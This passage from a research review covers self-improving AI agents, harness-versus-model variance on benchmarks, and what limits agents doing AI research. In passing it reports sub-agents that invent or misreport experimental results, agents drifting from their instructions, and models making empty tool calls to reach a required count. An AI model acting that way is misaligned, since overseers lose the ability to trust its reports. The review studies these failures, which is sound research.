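Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing model the scoring rules, reports of failed clicks, and a warning against strategies the browser did not support. These additions recovered 2.9 of the 5.0 points lost in one shuffled order and 1.1 of the 4.1 lost in the other. The scores were still below those without notes, and nobody has identified the cause of the remaining loss.

Sometimes a lesson is sound but the agent applies it too widely. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares agents before and after they add a lesson from one completed task. The lesson often helps with similar tasks but hurts performance on tasks near the edge of where it applies, and broad, vague lessons do more of this harm than specific ones. These errors can accumulate if the agent keeps every lesson that would have helped on the task that produced it. By that test, the stock agent would keep its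 rule to raise every order by 32%, because the rule would have prevented the shortage.

A better process for writing notes might help, but the results so far are discouraging. Yusen Hu's master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), builds on Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which an agent collects lessons in a written playbook. Hu gave the part of the system that writes the playbook its own memory, so that it could learn to write better lessons. Hu tested two versions, and neither reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld, where tasks are related and use the same apps. With a smaller model, the added memory produced a much longer playbook and worse results. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, ACE itself did not consistently outperform agents without a playbook.

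A harness could shorten an overgrown playbook by having the model rewrite it, but frequent rewriting can lose rarely needed details, as repeated compaction does.

Hu also examined 74 Toolathlon tasks, chosen because agents often failed them. All 74 reports describe a problem in the benchmark, and 35 also describe a fault in the agent's work. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the reports don't show how common such problems are overall. Still, an agent can receive a failing score without having done anything wrong. If it writes a lesson from each failure, some of the lessons will be about mistakes it didn't make.

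### Why do gains stall?

An agent that learns for longer has more chances to improve, but also more chances to fit its tools and notes too closely to the tasks it practises on. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows this overfitting in a deliberately difficult test. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, only some of them relevant. In each round, the system used the same 20 examples to propose a change to how it chose paragraphs or used its memory of earlier questions, and kept the change only if the score on those examples rose.

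On 100 separate questions, the average score over five runs was 5.06 points above the starting score after one round, but 2.15 points below it by the tenth. Although the loop had tested every change it kept, some changes pass by luck, as in the Self-Harness experiments. These changes accumulate as a system keeps reusing the same few examples.

More practice tasks don't remove the problem. In *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a system improved the harness of a frozen Claude Opus 4.8 using 120 legal tasks. It then ran the finished harness on 40 other legal tasks and three benchmarks of different office work.

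| Harness | Practice tasks | Other legal tasks | Other office work | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unrestricted editing | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restricted editing (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Unrestricted editing raised scores by 3.4 points on the practice tasks, 2.0 on other legal tasks and only 0.6 on other office work, while more than doubling the tokens used. The edits therefore seem to have fitted the harness to legal work in general as well as to the practice tasks.

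RRSI restricts both the changes that the model can propose and those that the system accepts. It allows fewer edits at a time in later rounds, so that it is easier to see which one helped, and it keeps a record of failed ideas. A separate check rejects edits that contain task names or answers. The system also measures how much the starting harness's score varies between runs, and rejects any version that falls further than this below the best score so far. If an edit uses more tokens, its score must rise enough to justify them:

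allowed increase in cost = β₀ + β₁ × gain in score,

where β₀ and β₁ are constants fixed in advance. Finally, the system marks parts of the harness for deletion if they haven't produced a gain in recent rounds.

With these restrictions, the harness improved less on the practice tasks but gained 3.9 points on other office work. The office score fell from 43.6 to 41.0 when Xia, Han and colleagues removed the restrictions on accepting edits, and to 41.9 when they instead removed the restrictions on proposing them. Unrestricted editing therefore stalled well before the frozen model had run out of room to improve.

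Even with restricted editing, an agent can improve mostly on the tasks it practiced. In a separate coding experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score rose by 14.1 points on the practice benchmark and by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference may be that the model already scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which left less room to improve.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) followed frozen models for longer. In the main experiment, each model played chess over 20 rounds of learning. Every game began with a fresh context and whatever tools, strategies and notes the model had saved. After each round, the model studied its 16 training games and revised what it had saved. The researchers measured its progress in 12 separate games against similar opponents and 12 against stronger ones.

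Some models kept their gains for many rounds. Against similar opponents, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five measurements, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Several other models hardly changed, and a few got worse. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

All the models had the same opportunities to learn, so the differences must depend on the models. To see what held them back, Singh and colleagues had a language model examine mistakes in the games and sort them into three groups:

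- the agent had saved nothing that covered the mistake,
- it had saved something relevant but didn't use it,
- it used what it had saved and still made the mistake.

Agents that improved little often left relevant tools and notes unused, so giving them more would not help much. Agents that improved a lot usually reused their tools and notes, but many of their remaining mistakes happened even when they did. In those cases, either the saved material was poor or the model applied it badly, and this method can't distinguish between the two. It also can't show whether using a saved item made a move better or worse.

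A single bad tool could also undo many rounds of progress. Claude Opus 5 had improved substantially at Go on a small board, but an error in making a tool in the last of 20 rounds caused its score to drop sharply. The system checked that new tools were valid and would run, but did not require them to improve play. A score check like the one in Self-Harness would probably have prevented this loss.

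A model that did well in one game did not always do well in another. NetHack is a long adventure game in which the player sees only part of the world. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average score from about 2,000 to about 6,000. According to a fitted curve, most of the rise came in the first 11 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol had learned more per dollar than any other model in the board games, but its NetHack score fell from about 570 to about 420.

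Gains can also slow without stopping. *The Trinity* (2026) reports that a system with a fixed model raised its average score on benchmarks it had not practised on from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds. The first round produced 15.6 of the 22 points, and the other three added 6.4. The system can renew its practice material between rounds, which may help it avoid overfitting to one set of tasks.

New practice material can also help show whether a model has reached its limit. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) notes that progress may level off because the feedback no longer reveals anything useful. Its system responds by examining failures in more detail, then moving to harder examples and finally to related tasks. The system also trains the model's weights, so later gains may come from a better model. If a frozen model started improving again after the same steps, the earlier feedback would have been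 the limit, and the model would still have had useful changes to find.

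## Does the model or the harness account for more of the score?

Several groups have tried to measure whether an agent's model or its harness affects its score more. Their answers differ mainly because they compare different models and harnesses. The harness accounts for most of the variation in scores when the models are about equally good and the harnesses range from bare to elaborate, while the model accounts for most of it when the models differ more and every harness is a finished product.

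### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often affects an agent's score at least as much as the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis and limit it to long tasks and comparisons between leading models of similar ability.

One argument for the harness's importance comes from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. The model sees only what the harness puts in the prompt, so the harness determines whether and when the model learns that a command failed. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't correct one if the harness never shows it the result.

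Public scores give the thesis some support. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. But different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues propose running every model in every harness and splitting the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from their mean) into three parts:

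total variance = model effect + harness effect + interaction.

The model effect is the variance of the models' average scores, and the harness effect is the variance of the harnesses' average scores. The remaining variance is the interaction, which arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. For example, a harness that checks the model's work helps a model that often declares success too early more than it helps a cautious one.

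They also calculate two simpler figures. Harness variance is how much one model's scores vary across harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance is how much the scores in one harness vary across models, averaged over the harnesses. They would consider the thesis refuted if model variance were larger than harness variance on long tasks with comparable models.

### Three models in three harnesses

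Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted every task twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per attempt.

- **Minimal.** This harness sends the model its whole history and long descriptions of every tool. It doesn't retry failed tool calls.
- **Improved.** This one keeps the prompt to about 32,000 tokens by summarising old steps and retrieving the relevant ones. It also offers fewer tools, explains errors more clearly and retries after temporary faults.
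- **Full.** This version adds a self-check after each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
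| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Harness variance was 18.48 and model variance 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Splitting the total variance of the nine scores attributes 87.5% to the harness, 3% to the model and 9.5% to the interaction. (These shares are arithmetic from the table.)

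The run records suggest why the harness mattered. In the minimal harness, an agent often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information in its long history, or broke something that had worked before. The improved harness produced smaller, more focused repairs and cut GPT-5.4's token use from 18.9 million to 9.7 million. The full harness caught repairs that fixed the reported fault but broke other tests.

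### How the choice of models and harnesses affects the ratio

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. They chose the three models for their nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4), so model variance was likely to be small. They also deliberately made one harness poor, which increased harness variance.

The table shows how the ratio changes with the choice of harnesses and models. The second row leaves out the minimal harness. The third keeps all three harnesses and adds an invented model that scores 20 points below GPT-5.4 in each.

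| Comparison | Harness variance | Model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grid | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Without the minimal harness | 9.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| With a much weaker fourth model | 16.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |

The thesis excludes weaker models but doesn't clearly define "comparable" ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboards used to judge comparability mix the effects of models and harnesses. The more closely matched the models are, the more likely the thesis is to hold, regardless of the harnesses.

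The harness may account for most of the variance in scores without being the binding limit, which here means the factor whose improvement would help the agent most. Its share can be large because one of the harnesses tested is poor. An agent that already has the full harness might still gain more from a better model than from further changes to the harness.

Some of the differences between models may be due to chance. If the 200 attempts behind each score were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error), calculated from a success rate of 58%, would be about 3.5 points. But the two runs of each combination differed by at most one point, so the second run adds little information about how the agent would do on other tasks. With 100 independent attempts, the standard error would be 4.9 points.

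Testing on the same tasks reduces the error in the differences between scores, because a hard task tends to lower all the scores. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the error in the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for GLM-5.1's gain of 13 points.

If the models are really equal, the true model variance is even smaller, so the main comparison still holds. But that possibility weakens the evidence that the best model depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues count how often two models swap places between two harnesses and find six reversals in nine comparisons. Six is the maximum for a grid of this size, but random rankings would average 4.5. Two of the six also depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of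 one attempt in 200.

The grid also can't show how much of the gain comes from better context handling. The improved harness scored an average of 4.8 points more than the minimal one, but it changed context, tools and error handling together. The full harness added another 5.2 points but shortened the history the same way the improved one did. So better shortening can explain at most about half of the total gain, unless the later checks worked only because of it.

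The experiment's limits may also have held the models back. Besides the 50-step limit, each reply could contain at most 4,096 tokens. GPT-5.4's best score was 63.5%, while the older GPT-5 solved 65.0% of the full 500 tasks with the basic harness in the tool-writing experiment described earlier. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but looser limits might have revealed larger differences between the models in the grid.

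### A grid in which the model matters more

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested more combinations of models and harnesses, with a wider range of models and no deliberately poor harness. They ran five open models with 26 to 120 billion parameters in five existing harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The 107 tasks involved clinical calculations, long patient histories, medical data and hospital websites. Each combination attempted every task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs.

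On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The harness accounted for less variance than the model in every kind of task, with the ratio of harness variance to model variance ranging from 0.18 for clinical calculations to 0.64 for patient histories.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the interaction adds the same amount to harness variance and model variance. Harness variance is therefore larger than model variance only if the harness effect is larger than the model effect. A large interaction brings the ratio of the two variances closer to 1 but can't change which is larger.

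These results don't refute the thesis, because the models were smaller than the leading ones and weren't chosen to be equally good. They do confirm how much the choice of models matters. Leaving out two models, so that only the three in the study's main table remain, raises the ratio for patient histories from 0.64 to 1.45 and reverses the answer.

The harness mattered mostly because it affected whether the agent answered at all. On calculations and patient histories, the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses with the same model. On the questions that an agent answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Claude Code and Codex usually produced an answer.

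The harnesses summarised their history in only 2% to 5% of runs, so full context windows can explain little of the gap between them. This may not hold for agents that work for much longer than an hour.

### Simple harnesses and elaborate ones

A self-improving agent that already has a simple, competent harness mainly needs to know whether a more elaborate one would do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial harnesses with the two that METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the basic agent loop, while Triframe uses extra model calls to propose and rate several actions before each step.

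To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the time horizons. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier tests with other models hadn't found major improvements either.

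METR considered several ways the test might have been unfair to the commercial harnesses. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. But people mostly use these products interactively, and METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 sometimes ended a Codex run by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. METR also calls its adaptations of the two products "rough around the edges".

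Another comparison gives a very different result. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is nearly twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in SEAL. A commercial harness can therefore be much better than one simple harness and no better than another, though the two comparisons also used different tasks.

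*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for simple harnesses. It compares a basic agent loop's results with published scores, mostly from the models' developers, on four coding benchmarks. The loop matched the published score, within its 95% margin of error, in 44 of 66 cases, exceeded it in 17 and fell short in five. Four of those five were on SWE-bench Pro, where the public test environments can leak the later history of the project being repaired. Gupta and colleagues found that this leak raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%.

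Their harness is simple but carefully made. It reports whether each command succeeded, rejects ambiguous edits and shows the model what each edit changed. It also adapts to different model families. Claude models worked better when told to make at least 50 tool calls, but Gemini and Grok often responded to the same instruction by making empty calls until they reached the target. The study is good evidence that an agent doesn't need an elaborate harness, but it isn't good evidence that one fixed harness suits every model. The researchers work at Amazon, which develops the software behind the harness, so they have an interest in it doing well.

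The choice of harness may affect token use more than success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. The same model's success rate differed by no more than 8 percentage points across harnesses, and only the largest of these gaps was clearly more than chance.

Cost also helps explain why MIT FutureTech's *Just a Wrapper?* reaches a conclusion closer to Zhang and colleagues'. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that records accuracy and price. After adjusting for price and benchmark, they found that harnesses explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. In the best cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare to two years of progress in making models cheaper to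 run.

Adjusting for price removes much of the advantage of a larger model that scores better but costs more. The analysis therefore compares the cost-efficiency of models and harnesses rather than how much each can raise the score. Most of the harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good harness or an easy test.

### Do better models depend less on the harness?

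If stronger models gain less from a good harness, each new model will reduce how much a self-improving agent gains from rewriting its harness. Evidence from small models supports the premise. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a harness for models that can run on a home computer and compared it with three others on 18 tasks. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.821 out of 1, while the best of the others scored 0.271.

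The scores averaged 0.886 and 0.631 across four models of up to 35 billion parameters. The average gap was therefore at most about 0.16 on the three larger models, compared with 0.55 on the smallest.

In the three harnesses other than Mingbird, the smallest model gave up within two minutes in 53 of its 54 runs, though it had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks the files the agent has produced and does not let it finish if they fail. On a separate set of tasks, turning off five of its six interventions at the end of a run lowered the score by 0.152. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, so the comparison may favour their system.

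Lin and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified partly fit this pattern, since the strongest models gained little from harness edits, though they also had less room to improve. The score gap between the weakest and strongest models was much larger than any change a harness edit could produce.

According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train models in interactive environments, where the models learn to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. This could make newer models less dependent on the harness, because they can do some of what older models needed it for. Guo and colleagues expect the division of work between model and harness to change, but they don't expect the harness to become unnecessary.

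The pattern does not always hold. Before collecting any data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published his predictions, including that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. He ran five models on general research questions in three harnesses: ReAct, one that made a plan before acting, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. He measured the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses.

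On the harder questions, the gap was 20 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. It was 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count runs stopped by a software fault as wrong answers. When Starace excluded the runs affected by the main fault, the gap rose to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Opus therefore gained more than the other Claude models from the two harnesses with explicit planning, the opposite of what he had predicted.

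This is good evidence against a simple rule that better models need less help, but the size of the gap is uncertain. ReAct had different tools from the other two harnesses, so it may have done worse for reasons other than planning. The fault stopped about a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions in the planning harnesses. If it stopped long runs more often, excluding the stopped runs would have left the easier questions and exaggerated the gap. Starace also ran every model without its reasoning mode, which could make a harness that requires a written plan more useful than usual.

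Zhang and colleagues argue that even much better models will still need feedback from the harness. They point out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that Claude Code's developers have redesigned components instead of removing them. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness handled its history better, which shows that even a very strong model can depend heavily on its harness.

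Their argument is convincing for a harness that hides necessary information, since no model can react to a test result it never receives. It is weaker for elaborate harnesses, because a model that can run commands can get much of its feedback by running tests, and METR's results suggest that a simple loop can be enough for this. Anthropic's experience with long software projects fits both sides, because better models made some parts of the harness unnecessary but not others.

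## What stops agents in actual AI research?

Agents that repair software get good feedback from test suites, but much of the work that produces better models has no such tests. Researchers have to choose questions, design experiments, run them and decide what the results show. In recent studies, agents ran experiments well but judged the results badly, and they did best where a benchmark could score their ideas. AI companies report that agents do a growing share of their research, but the published figures don't show what holds the agents back.

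### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade the agents' work.

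One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model has seen. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several companies, and had $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget and access to the web. It could start sub-agents and get reviews of its drafts from a sub-agent and three outside AI tools.

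The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and debugged rented GPU machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The original authors still rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1. The personas reviewer called the experiments "bizarre" and objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied. In the tables paper, the agent tried six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would help. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing too dense to follow.

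Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. The tables agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, which it spent on a paper about the negative result.

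### Was it context, the goal or judgement?

Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure in the agents' logs. The last column of the table, which relates each kind to the four limits, is this report's interpretation and not part of their classification.

| Failure | Example | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what makes good research | Broad conclusions from small, hand-picked data | Capability |
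| Uncreative responses to criticism | Adding caveats instead of redesigning an experiment | Capability |
| Failure to start again | Revising the same paper after every negative review | Capability, or the influence of the agent's own history |
| Poor use of time and money | Leaving more than half of the model budget unspent | Capability |
| Instruction drift | Exceeding the page limit and ignoring rules about exploration | Context or goal loss |

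The reviews are the best evidence that judgement was the main problem. The agents' own reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same flaws as the human experts. For example, it pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing would work. The agent had this criticism in writing, but it responded by narrowing its claims and gave serious flaws about as much weight as minor ones.

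Kirgis and colleagues attribute the instruction drift to context rot during compaction. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early in the run and later ignored them, but the study doesn't establish whether the rules were still in their context by then. The drift mattered either way, because NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for running onto a tenth page, but keeping to the page limit wouldn't have fixed their weak experiments.

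A bug in OpenClaw also provides some evidence about context. It forced the harness to reset the session 14 times in the tables run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost its accumulated context each time. Both runs failed in the same ways. The tables paper scored one point lower, but two runs on different questions aren't enough to tell whether the resets were responsible.

The researchers then repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This harness had the model read its instructions on every turn and sent it back to work with a new review if it stopped early. Sol used a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on synthetic changes. But rereading the instructions was evidently not enough to fix the research, because Sol's experiments were also too small and it made no original contribution.

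Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, so it had little left for larger experiments or for writing. A bigger budget might have helped Sol, but Opus didn't spend all of its money.

It is less clear why the agents didn't start again. They could have given the question to a sub-agent with an empty context, but they rarely did. Some of the study's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on their first approach. If they were stuck, they may have been following the history in their context, much as the trading agents in earlier experiments copied their own past purchases.

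With reasoning, Opus wrote better and read more deeply than in pilot runs without it, but it made the same mistakes. The weakness that spoiled the research also showed when Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness using the pilot logs. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the underlying problems. GPT-5.6 Luna had similar trouble diagnosing failures in its own harness.

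The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research. They disclose that some core team members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team's expectations didn't always hold, though. In a survey before the experiments, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and the agents resolved all but one.

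### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

Agents show a similar weakness in other sciences. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on tasks from eight fields, with more than 25,000 runs in total. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as working out which ions a chemical sample contains.

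They then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the type and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. They estimated reasoning ability separately for each AI model in each field, so the 41.4% does not purely reflect differences between models.

As in the earlier comparisons, the shares depend on which models and harnesses were tested. Here both harnesses were basic loops, while the models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

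To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step, for example as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered evidence that it then did not use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 7% of runs included several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

The agent had just obtained the evidence it ignored, so these failures don't look like lost information. But ignoring a result does no harm when the next step is the same whatever the result shows. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of runs) on tasks with a known procedure, which they generally found easier, and least often (60%) on tasks that required hypotheses.

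A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers put the opening steps of a successful run into the agent's history and let it continue from there. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps were enough to improve results. On chemical analysis, identifying molecules from spectra, and planning how to synthesise a compound, agents improved only when given all but the last one or two steps of the solution.

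A longer start gave the agents more of the necessary information and a history of sound reasoning, but they still couldn't finish the harder tasks. This suggests that they were limited by capability, though errors that accumulate over the remaining steps may also contribute.

### Research with a score

Agents do much better when they can measure whether an idea works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each, the agents proposed training methods and data that would improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving general ability.

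The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents probably hadn't just found ways to raise particular scores.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers attempted the same problems, with up to eight hours each, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans didn't refine their methods through repeated attempts and the agents' figure is for their best method. Still, starting the agents with the humans' ideas didn't improve their results, so a shortage of good first ideas doesn't seem to have limited them.

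These results are compatible with the two rejected papers. An agent with a reliable benchmark can discard a bad method because it scores low, without judging the method itself. Kirgis's agents had to decide whether their data were suitable and whether a negative result meant anything, and they could not use a score to answer either question.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes vaguely defined tasks that people find hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Some errors are easier to catch. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent found the problem each time because it had instructions to double-check their work.

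### What AI companies measure

AI companies can observe far more research than any outside experiment can, but they choose and report their own measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

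OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

The intervention count doesn't show what the agents lacked. A researcher may have supplied a missing file, restated the goal or rejected a bad experiment, and each points to a different limit. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary. Failed tasks would probably be more useful for finding out what stops an agent, but the count leaves them out.

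OpenAI sorted agents' output by type of work and found that every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This could be because agents plan badly, or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale developed by Epoch AI to rate how much of each kind of research work AI does. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

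Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages. Such records can show that a person took part in a task, but not whether the agent would have failed without that person. The share of work that AI leads could also rise without research speeding up by the same amount.

Outside reviews have so far raised more doubts than they have resolved. In May, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed questions. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June report on self-improvement did not separate gains from AI doing research from gains due to more computing power, more data and human-led work.

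METR's more extensive *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. METR saw non-public evidence from inside the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about it. Even with good access, it is hard to tell how much agents speed up research, let alone what limits them.

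### Limits outside the agent

Factors other than the agent's context, goal or ability can also slow a research project. Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of coding, three weeks of waiting for experiments and one week of reviewing code. If agents make the coding eight times faster, the project takes 4.75 weeks, which is about 2.1 times faster. Doubling the coding speed again would save less than three days, while halving the wait for experiments would save a week and a half.

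This is an example of Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this, because agents write so much code that human review has become the constraint. That constraint is only partly independent of the agents' capability, since more reliable code would need less review.

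Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the overall effect of coding agents at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All of his models implied that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that each line of code was worth as much as before. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

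Computing power is harder to replace with better software, because testing an idea for a new model often means training one. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

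In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run GPT-6 Astra after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments that could use the GPUs, which suggests that spare computing power at OpenAI doesn't stay unused for long. The restriction also shows that safety rules can limit research with a particular model, however capable it is.

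*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how such limits affect the whole cycle in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The strength of a cycle depends on the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a 10% improvement in models raises research output by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5, and that each 10% rise in research output improves models by 8%, an elasticity of 0.8. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so the first improvement leads to another of 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, until the total levels off at about 17%. If a shortage of computing power limited the first rise in research output to 2%, and later rises in proportion, the total would be about 12%. Progress would sustain itself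 only if the product were at least 1.

By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, these feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. The researchers also distinguish narrow ability, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from broader ability at economically valuable work. If agents improve only at tasks that a benchmark can score, the parts of research that need judgement will slow the cycle even with enough computing power.

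## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

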